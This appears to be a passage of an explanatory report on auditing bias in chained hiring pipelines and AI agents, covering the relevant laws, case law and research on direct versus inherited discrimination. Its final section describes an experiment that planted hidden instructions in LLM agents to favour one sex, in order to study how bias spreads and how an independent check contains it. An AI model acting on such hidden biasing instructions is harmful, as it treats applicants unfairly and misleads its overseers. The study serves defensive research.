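The study also tested whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. It ran 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models, and every person received a recommendation from at least 52, or about 11%. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their real choices through other applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts someone in the pool a recruiter might consider, so getting an interview would take more applications.

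The data have several other limits:

- They end in 2022 and cover one vendor's games, so they may not describe language models that read résumés.
- They cover one stage. The study doesn't know how recruiters used the recommendations or whom the employers hired, and so can't say whether later decisions widened or narrowed the gaps.
- About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their counts of affected people and positions too low. The effect on the impact ratios themselves depends on who chose not to answer.
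- They contain no measure of job performance, so nobody can tell which rejected applicants would have done well.

A vendor can repeat the cross-employer analysis, but an individual employer can't do so with only its own records. The vendor could also tell clients how often its models reject the same people.

### What New York City's audits cover

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known law that requires employers to calculate impact ratios for hiring software. Employers that use an automated employment decision tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

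The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Comparing groups at the median can make a strict screen look fairer than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with averages 0.25 standard deviations apart. The published audit would show the impact ratio at the median, which is 0.82, even if the employer advances only the top 10%, where the ratio is 0.64.

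The city's rules also let a vendor collect data from several employers for one audit. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the official worked example appears to merge all the data, which hides the differences between jobs and even between employers. Under that method, pymetrics could have reported its combined ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning the 82 positions where the ratio was below 0.8.

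The law doesn't cover the whole pipeline. An audit covers only the people the tool assessed, so it omits anyone a search never found or an earlier stage rejected. It also omits what recruiters do with the results. An employer with three agents could publish three audits, but multiplying their ratios would give a ratio for the whole pipeline only if each audit was limited to people who passed the previous stage.

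Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at 32 companies, where the department had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. A violation is a failure to comply with the law's requirements, so the count doesn't show how many of the tools were biased. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

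Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An employer that posts no audit may have broken the law or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, and an outsider usually can't tell which. New York City Council's later *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees, but it doesn't change what a hiring audit must calculate.

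### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has moved away from using disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work. That includes dismissing lawsuits, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

In June 2026 the Justice Department went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they create liability for unequal results without regard to intent and push employers to make decisions based on race. It interprets Title VII as imposing three conditions:

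1. The employer needs only a reasonable business purpose for the practice. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumed to be related to the job.
2. The plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
3. The plaintiff must identify an alternative that works equally well, costs no more and has less disparate impact.

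The second condition matters most for a chain of agents. The opinion criticises the Guidelines for making an employer look for the cause once the total process shows adverse impact, and instead requires the plaintiff to identify the cause from the start. But the employer and its vendors usually hold the stage-by-stage records. An applicant may know only that they were rejected, without knowing which agent rejected them.

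Former EEOC leaders dispute this interpretation. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC rescinds 40-year-old guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated Title VII's bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides the executive branch, but it doesn't bind the courts or repeal Title VII. It also leaves aside age discrimination, which a different law covers.

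The Office of Legal Counsel described the Guidelines as "still in effect today", but agencies have been dismantling them:

- The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its rules on federal hiring, effective 31 July 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.
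- The EEOC sent its proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. Its published schedule projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The change would not affect how other agencies apply them.

Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the federal instructions for measuring adverse impact, but employers could still be held liable for it. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises them to keep monitoring. Applicants can still bring their own cases, and *Teal* interprets the statute rather than the Guidelines.

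The EEOC is also giving up a source of data on final results. Since 1966, larger employers had reported the race and sex of their workers. In July 2026 the agency proposed ending those reports, and in December it voted two to one to do so, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (Hsu, 2026). The reports covered employees and not applicants, so they could not show which screening stage created a gap, but they could still prompt someone to look for the cause.

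### State laws, the EU and the case against Workday

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). California's regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The record-keeping may be the most useful part for evaluating a pipeline, since without it nobody can reconstruct who failed at which stage.

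These laws address an employer's use of AI in a decision, which is a broader scope than an audit of one tool. But neither state requires an employer to calculate an impact ratio for its whole pipeline.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It places duties on providers of these systems and employers that use them, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so employers will need to check the current start date. The Act regulates each AI system according to its intended purpose, so an employer that connects systems from three providers could receive three sets of compliance documents, none of which describes how the systems behave together.

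*Mobley v. Workday* raises the question of whether a court can examine a vendor's software across many employers at once. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

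In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday objected that the applicants had sought different jobs from different employers. Lin found that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older applicants, but she did not decide whether it had. The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII doesn't cover the surviving collective claim because that claim concerns age.

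The pymetrics study shows why the statistics in such a case will be difficult. Older and younger applicants probably seek different jobs, so a ratio that combines all employers could show a gap that doesn't exist within any single job, or hide one that exists within many. Employers may also configure the same software differently or ignore its recommendations. A fair test would compare applicants within each job before combining the results, and would separate employers that relied on the recommendations from those that didn't.

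### What each rule examines

| Rule or case | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| *Connecticut v. Teal* | A single stage that can reject people | Small gaps at several stages that add up, and criteria merged into one overall score |
| Uniform Guidelines, where still applied | The total process for one job, then its components if the total shows adverse impact | A stage whose gap later stages offset, and people who never applied |
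| Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII | One practice that the plaintiff can prove caused the gap | Gaps that several practices cause together, or that have a plausible business reason |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | One automated tool, sometimes with data from many jobs and employers combined | Gaps within jobs, strict cutoffs, earlier rejections and recruiters' decisions |
| Illinois and California rules | An employer's use of AI in employment decisions | Rejections of the same person by several employers |
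| EU AI Act | Each high-risk AI system and how an employer uses it | Effects that appear only when systems from different providers run in sequence |
| Age claim in *Mobley v. Workday* | One vendor's recommendation system across many employers | Differences between jobs and in how employers used the recommendations |

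## Separating a stage's own bias from bias it inherits

A stage can show a large gap between groups without treating anyone differently because of their group. The gap may come from earlier decisions, or from the ratings, summaries and records those decisions produced. An evaluator has to know the source before changing anything, because retraining a stage that only passes on inherited bias will do little to reduce the gap.

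A stage discriminates directly when it treats two files differently even though they are identical except for the person's group. It inherits a disparity when it treats identical files the same way, but something earlier made the files unequal. The usual test for direct discrimination swaps the name on an application and checks whether the decision changes, but a stage can pass this test and still carry forward an inherited disparity.

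Suppose a résumé agent reads applications from 100 men and 100 equally qualified women. It rejects nobody, but it rates 70 of the men and 40 of the women "strong" and the rest "adequate". A shortlisting agent then advances 80% of the people rated strong and 20% of those rated adequate, regardless of their names. It advances 62 men (56 + 6) and 44 women (32 + 12), an impact ratio of 0.71. Swapping the names on the shortlisting agent's files changes nothing, so an auditor who tested only that agent would find no bias. Comparing men and women with the same rating would also show no bias, because the bias is in the ratings.

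*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) develops a way to measure inherited disparities, which it calls systemic discrimination. Their 2022 working paper gives the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court's first disparate-impact case. Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company. It applied the rule equally to Black and white employees, so a swapped-name test would have found no difference in treatment. The rule still shut out Black employees who could do the work but, partly because of discrimination in schools, had no diploma.

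### Choosing where to start measuring

The size of an inherited disparity depends on the point at which the evaluator starts counting people as equal. In a 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues explain this with an invented example. A nurse takes a patient's history, and a doctor reads the nurse's notes before deciding whether to recommend cancer screening. Three economists measure racial discrimination in the doctor's recommendations:

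- One gives the doctor identical notes for Black and white patients. The doctor recommends screening somewhat more often for the Black patients.
- Another gives patients identical histories to tell the nurse. The nurse describes the white patients' histories in more serious language, and white patients get slightly more recommendations.
- The last compares patients who have the same cancer status. White patients get many more recommendations, largely because Black patients are less likely to know their family's medical history.

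All three are right. The doctor seems to know that the nurse's notes are skewed and partly corrects for it. An auditor who saw only the doctor's decisions would report a bias in favour of Black patients, and removing that bias would widen the racial gap between patients who had told the nurse the same thing.

An evaluator of a hiring chain has to define "equally qualified." It could mean having the same file at the stage being evaluated, the same original application, or the same ability to do the job. Total discrimination is the gap between people who are equal at the chosen starting point, and it equals the direct part plus the inherited part.

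### The iterated audit

An ordinary swapped-name test holds everything except the name fixed. An iterated audit also lets the earlier decision change the file, as it would in practice. With two stages, it works like this:

1. Choose the starting point.
2. Run a swapped-name test at the earlier stage, to see how it treats people who are equal at that point.
3. Run another at the later stage while holding the earlier stage's output fixed. This gives the direct part of the later gap.
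4. Measure how much the earlier stage's output changes the later decision.
5. Combine these results to get the total gap at the later stage, and subtract the direct part. What remains is inherited.

Because of step 4, an evaluator can't just add up the two swapped-name results. A small bias in the first stage matters a lot if the later stage relies heavily on the first stage's output, and a large one may not matter if the later stage ignores or corrects it. Researchers can estimate the effect of each possible value when the first stage's output is simple, such as whether someone has work experience. If the output is text, they can produce realistic versions for each group and submit those to the later stage.

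Bohren and colleagues used the simpler method to study how discrimination accumulates from one job to the next. They sent fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to five US automotive companies. The applicants had distinctively Black or white names, and some had held one earlier job. The companies were in the sector with the largest racial gap in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, so the results don't represent employers in general.

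| | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An audit that used only experienced applicants would show the 4-point gap. But discrimination against inexperienced applicants also affects who gets experience. To measure this, Bohren and colleagues counted local openings (the median was eight) and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. Their answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it.

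As a rough calculation, suppose everyone applies for eight openings in each round and the decisions are independent. Then 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants find a first job. In the next round, 82% and 62% find one, a gap of 20 points. If Black applicants had gained experience at the white rate, 71% would have found a job in that round, so about 9 of the 20 points come from the earlier round. In Bohren and colleagues' own estimate, direct discrimination similarly leaves out nearly half of total discrimination at the median number of openings. The inherited part is smaller when there are very few openings, because few people of either race get experience, and when there are very many, because nearly everyone does.

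The estimate relies on managers' recollections of how often they make offers. The narrowing of the callback gap with experience is also less certain than the table suggests. With controls for city, it was 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.4.

The other experiment used text. Bohren and colleagues gave ChatGPT identical résumés with men's and women's names and had it write recommendation letters. They then asked 296 hiring managers in science and engineering to rate candidates' chances of advancing and estimate their hourly pay. The managers' answers affected which real candidates they were later shown, so they had a reason to answer honestly. There were three kinds of application:

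| Set | Name on the application | Recommendation letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's | Written for a man |
| B | Woman's | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Woman's | Written for a woman |

Comparing A with B is a swapped-name test, and it found only small, statistically insignificant differences. Comparing B with C isolates the effect of the letters, and those written for women lowered the hiring rating by 0.27 standard deviations and expected pay by 0.43. In total (A compared with C), women scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on the hiring rating and 0.31 lower on expected pay. Nearly all of the gap in hiring ratings was therefore inherited from the letters. On pay, the managers slightly favoured women when the letters were the same, though not significantly.

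Bohren and colleagues also scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and being a standout. These scores explained almost none of the gap, so an auditor who checked the letters for such words could have missed the problem. However, ChatGPT wrote all the letters to resemble four initial examples, one for each fictitious candidate, so some of the effect could come from quirks of those four.

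Warning the later decision-maker may not be enough. In an experiment in the 2022 working paper, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers about earlier discrimination that had left Black applicants with less work experience. Managers still rated Black applicants with the lower level of experience about 0.2 standard deviations below white applicants, and most of that gap was inherited. In a separate laboratory experiment, participants knew exactly how a performance signal was biased. Those who saw the signal itself corrected for part of the bias, but those who saw only another participant's assessment made no significant correction, perhaps because they assumed that person had already corrected for it.

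### Splitting a gap between two human stages

Researchers can't send fictitious families through a child-protection system, but they can sometimes use the way cases reach decision-makers to study bias. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied foster care in Michigan using more than 200,000 calls about suspected child maltreatment. A hotline screener decides whether each call should be investigated, and about 60% are. An investigator then visits the family and decides whether to seek foster care. About 3.4% of investigations lead to foster care.

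The study starts with a child's risk of further maltreatment at home, measured by whether a new investigation would begin within six months. Nobody can observe this outcome for children in foster care, so the selective labels problem arises again.

Baron and colleagues could avoid this problem because cases reach both screeners and investigators almost at random. Each call goes to the screener who has waited longest, and investigators in a local team take turns, so those working in the same place and period see similar mixes of children. If one screener's calls almost never led to foster care, nearly all of those children would stay at home, and their outcomes would show the average risk among all children reported. They estimated that average by extrapolating from screeners with low placement rates, and found 12.9% for Black children and 14.1% for white children. Higher risk therefore can't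 explain why Black children enter foster care more often.

Once the average risk is known, the screen-in rate for children at risk can be found by subtraction. Suppose 140 of 1,000 reported children would experience further maltreatment at home, and records show that 56 of them were screened out. The other 84 must have been screened in, which is 60% of the children at risk. Repeating this for each race, and for children not at risk, gives each race's screen-in rate among children with the same risk. The investigation stage needs its own random assignment because the children who reach it have a different average risk from all those reported.

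| Decision | Gap between Black and white children at the same risk | Gap as a share of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Screener sends the call for investigation | 5.0 points | 8% |
| Investigator places the child in foster care | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Call ends in foster care | 1.1 points | 55% |

The overall gap splits into a part for each stage:

overall gap = (screening gap × placement rate among investigated white children) + (investigation gap × screening-in rate for Black children)

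With average rates, the screeners' part is about 5.0 points × 3.0%, or 0.15 points, and the investigators' part is about 1.7 points × 63%, or 1.1 points. An equally valid version swaps the two groups' rates, which raises the screeners' part to about 0.21 points. In the full calculation, which treats high-risk and low-risk children separately, the screeners' share is 13–19% of the overall gap. Their share is small, even though their gap is the largest in points, because so few investigations end in foster care.

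If investigators treated equally risky children equally, some of the foster-care gap would remain because more Black children would still reach them. A study of investigators alone would miss that share. It would also miss that Black families face more investigations than white families at the same risk, which is a burden even when the child stays at home.

Controlling for the details in the case file doesn't solve the problem. When Baron and colleagues did this, the screening gap fell from 5.0 points to 3.7, and the investigation gap fell from 1.7 to 1.0. But the details don't fully capture risk. Some may also reflect discrimination, so controlling for them can remove part of the bias the evaluator wants to measure.

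The gap was only about half a percentage point among children who were not at risk, but among those who were, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children entered foster care. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved outcomes for children like these, so the gap may mean that white children at risk get too little protection. An evaluator who finds unequal treatment also has to work out which group it harms.

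The study has two main weaknesses. A new investigation starts with a new report, so if people report Black families more readily, the data overstate Black children's risk and understate the gap. The method also assumes that screeners and investigators affect later maltreatment only through foster care. Baron and colleagues relaxed this assumption in several ways and still found a gap at the investigation stage. The study doesn't cover bias among hotline callers, and the whole system inherits any disparity they create.

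### When the records cover only survivors

Researchers disagree about what records of survivors can show about bias, partly because they want to answer different questions.

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) studied police use of force, where records cover only people officers stopped. Suppose officers have 100 serious and 100 minor encounters with civilians of each race, and they stop everyone in the serious encounters but only Black civilians in the minor ones.

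| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious encounters | 100 (force used in 50) | 100 (force used in 40) |
| Stops in minor encounters | 100 (force used in 10) | 0 |
| Force as a share of stops | 30% | 40% |
| Force as a share of all encounters | 30% | 20% |

Officers used more force against Black civilians in serious encounters, and also used force in minor encounters where they would have left a white civilian alone. These minor stops lower the average force used against Black civilians, so the stop records make it look as if officers treat white civilians more harshly.

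Knox and colleagues ask how much of the force used against stopped civilians happened because of race, including force in stops that race caused. In this example, that is 20 of the 60 uses of force against Black civilians. Answering the question with real data requires knowing what share of stops were discriminatory, and stop records don't contain that information. Using estimates from earlier research, they calculated that 39% of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians in New York's records was discriminatory. If they had assumed the stops were unbiased, the figure would have been 10%. Their later *Corrigendum* concerns the assumed share of discriminatory stops in separate estimates for Black and Hispanic civilians, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the finding that assuming unbiased stops underestimates discrimination.

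Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, study only the later decision. In their main example, a prosecutor reads a police report and decides whether to charge someone who has been arrested. They ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the report had given a different race. Because the arrest happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, researchers can isolate the prosecutor's own discrimination even if the arrests were biased. In the policing example, the nearest equivalent is the 10-point difference in force during serious encounters.

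This approach needs two conditions:

- **Subset ignorability.** Among people who reached the stage and have the same recorded information, perceived race must be unrelated to how the decision-maker would treat the case if it were described as involving a Black or a white person. This fails if, for example, prosecutors saw witness statements that the analyst didn't, and white people's cases had more of them.
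- **Overlap.** Comparable people from each group must have reached the stage. In the policing example, nobody can compare how officers treat Black and white civilians in minor stops, because they never stop white civilians in minor encounters.

Knox and colleagues argue that the assumption needed to isolate the later decision's own bias is untenable in policing, because records leave out things like an officer's suspicion. That objection is strong when the same officer decides on the spot whether to stop someone and whether to use force, but much weaker for an AI agent that sees only a logged file, because the auditor can read everything the agent read.

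However, Gaebler and colleagues' question excludes inherited disparities by design. If police reports describe Black suspects more harshly, a prosecutor who responds equally to equally harsh reports isn't discriminating in this sense. The answer helps an evaluator decide whether one agent needs correcting, but it doesn't show how the whole chain has affected applicants. Measuring that requires including the people whom earlier stages rejected.

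Knox and colleagues show that, given their other assumptions, analysts could estimate the overall effect of race by adding only the total number of police encounters with each group. Police rarely have those counts, but an employer that keeps its application log has the equivalent.

### What an outcome test can get wrong

Another way to look for bias among survivors is an outcome test, which compares how groups do after a decision. In policing, researchers compare how often stops of each group turn up evidence of a crime. In hiring, they can compare the later performance of men and women who passed a screen. If the women do better on average, the screen may have set a higher bar for them.

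Comparing the average success rates of those who pass can misidentify which group a screen favours. Suppose a screen passes men who have at least a 50% chance of doing the job well, but requires at least a 60% chance for women. Of the 200 men who pass, 100 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 55% chance. Of the 120 women who pass, 20 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 65% chance. About 73% of the men and 69% of the women will do well, so by the outcome test the screen appears to favour women, even though their threshold is higher.

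The average can mislead because it depends on both where the cutoff is and how many people are far above it. It is better to compare people who only just passed, of whom 55% of the men and 65% of the women will do well. An agent's logged scores make these people easy to find, but there may be few of them, and only those who also passed every later stage will have performance records. If a later stage rejects the weaker borderline women but keeps the weaker borderline men, this comparison will also mislead.

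Even a good outcome test doesn't separate direct discrimination from inherited disparity. A shortlisting agent could apply the same cutoff score to everyone and still require more ability from women, because the résumé agent had underrated them.

### Rerunning an AI pipeline with the earlier output changed

Studies of human decisions depend on fictitious applicants or convenient assignment rules. An auditor with access to the AI agents can instead rerun the same application and change the name at any stage. With two agents and two names, this takes four runs per application, one for each combination of the name the résumé agent sees and the name the shortlisting agent sees.

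Suppose the shortlisting agent from the first example now has a bias of its own, and advances only 60% of the women rated strong instead of 80%. The number advanced per 100 applications would be:

| | Shortlisting agent sees a man's name | Shortlisting agent sees a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé agent saw a man's name | 62 | 48 |
| Résumé agent saw a woman's name | 44 | 36 |

The total gap is 26 points (62 − 36). Reading across a row gives the shortlisting agent's direct discrimination, and reading down a column gives the inherited disparity. With the ratings produced under men's names, 14 points are direct and 12 are inherited. With the ratings produced under women's names, 8 are direct and 18 are inherited. The split differs because the shortlisting agent discriminates only among people rated strong, and more people are rated strong under men's names. Averaging the two splits, one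 of the options Bohren and colleagues give, yields 11 points of direct discrimination and 15 of inherited disparity. An auditor should report the range as well as the average.

The full procedure is:

1. For a sample of real applications, save everything each agent received and produced, with the model version, instructions and settings.
2. Make a copy of each application with the group signals changed. These include pronouns and email addresses as well as names.
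3. Run both copies through the résumé agent and save each handoff. If the agent rejects someone, record the rejection but have it produce a handoff anyway, so that the shortlisting agent can be tested on everyone.
4. Give the shortlisting agent all four combinations. Change the names and pronouns inside each handoff to match the rest of the file, or the agent may react to the mismatch.
5. Run each combination several times. A gap matters only if it is larger than the agents' random variation would explain.
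6. Calculate the results once with the résumé agent's rejections overridden and once with them in force. The overridden version tests the shortlisting agent on all applicants, and the other shows what would happen to them in practice.

In a longer chain, the auditor can change the name from one stage onward, rerun the chain from there, and repeat this for each starting stage. The difference between the results of starting at one stage and starting at the next is the earlier stage's contribution to the final gap. As with two agents, that contribution can depend on which name the other stages see.

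Swapping names reveals only disparities that the pipeline itself creates. If discrimination by past employers left an applicant with less experience, both copies of the application will show the same short work history. To measure the effect of that history, the auditor has to change it too, as Bohren and colleagues did when they added an earlier job. The auditor should base the size of the change on outside evidence of how much experience the group has lost to discrimination, because the pipeline's logs don't record it.

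## Testing what one agent passes to the next

Rerunning a pipeline with the name changed shows how much of a group gap passes from one agent to another. An evaluator has to change the handoff itself to learn which part of it carries the gap, or what happens to errors unrelated to group.

In a chain of numerical tests, an applicant's typing score has no effect on how the next test marks their arithmetic. The two tests may make correlated errors, but only because they measure similar things. A language-model agent, however, often reads what the previous agent wrote, so its judgment depends partly on that agent's judgment. Suppose a résumé agent overlooks an applicant's nursing licence. The next agent may repeat the mistake, or strengthen it by writing that the applicant can't legally practise. It may also correct the mistake by finding the licence in the original résumé. Or the mistake may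 have no further effect because nothing later depends on it.

The overlap test described earlier hides the first agent's output from the second. Running the second agent again with that output visible shows how it changes the second agent's decisions. In the earlier example, the second agent passed 156 of the 240 unqualified people whom the first had passed. If it passes 200 of them after reading the first agent's notes, the notes account for 44 extra wrongful passes.

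### What each kind of handoff hides

| Handoff | What the next agent can't see |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | How close the decision was, and why |
| Score | Which evidence produced it, and whether a middling score means average evidence or missing evidence |
| Summary | Anything the summary omits, so an unmentioned qualification looks like one the applicant lacks |
| Stated reason | Evidence on the other side, and any influence on the decision that the reason leaves out |
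| All earlier agents' outputs | Anything in the original file that no earlier agent mentioned |
| Any of these plus the original file | Very little, though the handoff can still affect how the agent reads the file |

Telling the next agent only that an applicant passed is safer than also sending a score or summary. Every applicant who reaches that agent has passed, so this information gives it no reason to prefer one over another. Scores and summaries differ between applicants, so mistakes in them can change who gets through.

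### Résumé summaries that change with the name

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested whether an applicant's name affects a summary that leaves the name out. They built 1,073 résumés from the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of job tasks, paired them with real job postings, and gave each résumé names typical of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Four models (GPT-4o-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families) wrote 982,656 summaries. Each summary was supposed to have three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how the applicant's experience fit the job. No summary contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, and 99.6% omitted the first name.

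On average, the name made almost no difference, with length varying by less than one word between groups and tone by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences stayed largely faithful to the résumé. Most differences were in the fourth sentence, and large ones were rare. For one chief executive application, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that rates how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90, respectively.

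To see whether such differences affect decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table covers Gemma's summaries of 5,000 sets of eight applications, where the applications in each set differed only in the name.

| Model scoring the applicant | What it read | Sets with scores at least 2 points apart | Pairs of names with different results at a pass mark of 6 |
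|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The evaluative sentence was unstable on its own, but the full summary was about as stable as the résumé. The factual sentences seem to have offset most of the variation, but not all of it. In the 10% of sets where the evaluative sentence varied most, scores from the full summary differed by at least 2 points 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the résumé.

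Comparing group averages would have missed the changes in individual scores. The models that read résumés gave some groups consistently higher scores. When models read only the fourth sentence, that pattern almost disappeared, but individual scores changed more. If swapping names moves 30 women from fail to pass and 30 other women from pass to fail, the women's selection rate and impact ratio stay the same, although 60 people get a different result. An evaluator therefore has to count changed decisions as well as compare rates.

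When a name swap changed the summary's fourth sentence a lot, rerunning the summary under the same name also changed it a lot in 72–88% of cases, so much of the instability did not come from the names. A rerun is an easy way to find most of the fragile cases, and it needs no demographic data.

ChatGPT's recommendation letters in Bohren and colleagues' experiment showed a more consistent pattern, with lower ratings for women. The summaries here had a fixed format and neutral pronouns, which may have made a consistent slant less likely. The four models are also old, so the percentages are a weak guide to current systems.

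### Why some groups of agents amplify bias and others suppress it

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) found that bias usually grows along a chain of agents. They used 70 scenarios, such as choosing who should get a kidney, a visa or a job offer, each describing three people of different ages, genders and races. Four copies of one model took turns dividing 100% among the three people, each after reading the scenario and all the earlier agents' reasons. The researchers measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the three shares are equal and rises as they become less equal. Shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.27, and 70%, 20% and 10% give 0.40.

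For seven of the eight models, the last agent's average Gini was higher than the first's. It rose from 0.08 to 0.11 with GPT-4o and from 0.27 to 0.38 with DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 0.15 to 0.12 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Giving the agents different professions or connecting them in more complex ways generally didn't prevent the rise. In one version, the third agent had to re-evaluate the earlier analyses. That lowered the Gini for six models, but the final agent then raised it for all eight. With the two DeepSeek models, bias grew more when each agent read every earlier opinion than when it read only the one just before it.

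This is weak evidence about hiring, partly because the prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender. A rising Gini also shows only that the agents favour someone more strongly, not that they choose a different person. The candidates weren't always equally qualified. In one job scenario, they had 60, 100 and 50 years of experience, and only the last had launched a diversity initiative. That candidate's share rose from 50% to 60%, which counts as growing bias even though the candidates differed in qualifications. A falling Gini can mislead too. In a dating-app scenario, the last agent returned to nearly equal shares because it answered a question about insurance claims instead.

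The agents in Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had more evidence to work with. They predicted which school students would fail a course, using records such as earlier grades and absences. Wu and colleagues planted the bias themselves, with a hidden instruction to favour girls or boys in borderline cases. They compared three arrangements:

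- A predictor worked alone.
- An explainer described patterns in the data, and the predictor read that description.
- A conventional statistical model made its own predictions as well. When it agreed with the language-model predictor, the system used the statistical model's result, and when they disagreed, a judge agent decided.

The measure adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the girls' rate falls from 30% to 20% and the boys' rises from 30% to 35%, the bias is 15 percentage points. The table shows the results, in the same unit, for instructions to favour girls in the mathematics data.

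| Arrangement and biased agents | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone, biased | 8.8 | 17.1 | 38.7 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| With explainer, only explainer biased | 6.6 | −3.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| With explainer, only predictor biased | 16.5 | 7.6 | 47.6 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| With statistical model and judge, only predictor biased | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
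| With statistical model and judge, all three agents biased | 10.3 | 9.0 | 36.6 | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| Sum of the three agents' separate effects in that arrangement | 7.0 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 12.8 | 19.4 |

The row where only the explainer was biased is the clearest test of a handoff, because the predictor had no biased instruction of its own. Bias clearly passed from the explainer to the predictor with Gemini 3 and probably with Qwen, while the other results were too close to zero to tell. An unbiased explainer reduced the effect of a biased predictor for three models and increased it for two.

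Adding the statistical model and judge cut the effect of a biased predictor by an average of 74%. The statistical model had no prompt in which to plant a bias, so it served as an independent check. The protection weakened when the judge was biased too. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents together can produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. When all three agents were biased, Gemini 3 clearly exceeded that sum, GPT-5.4 exceeded it by an amount within the margin of error, and the other three models fell below it. The test set had only about 80 students. Because the bias was planted, the results show how bias spreads but don't measure how much a normal pipeline contains.

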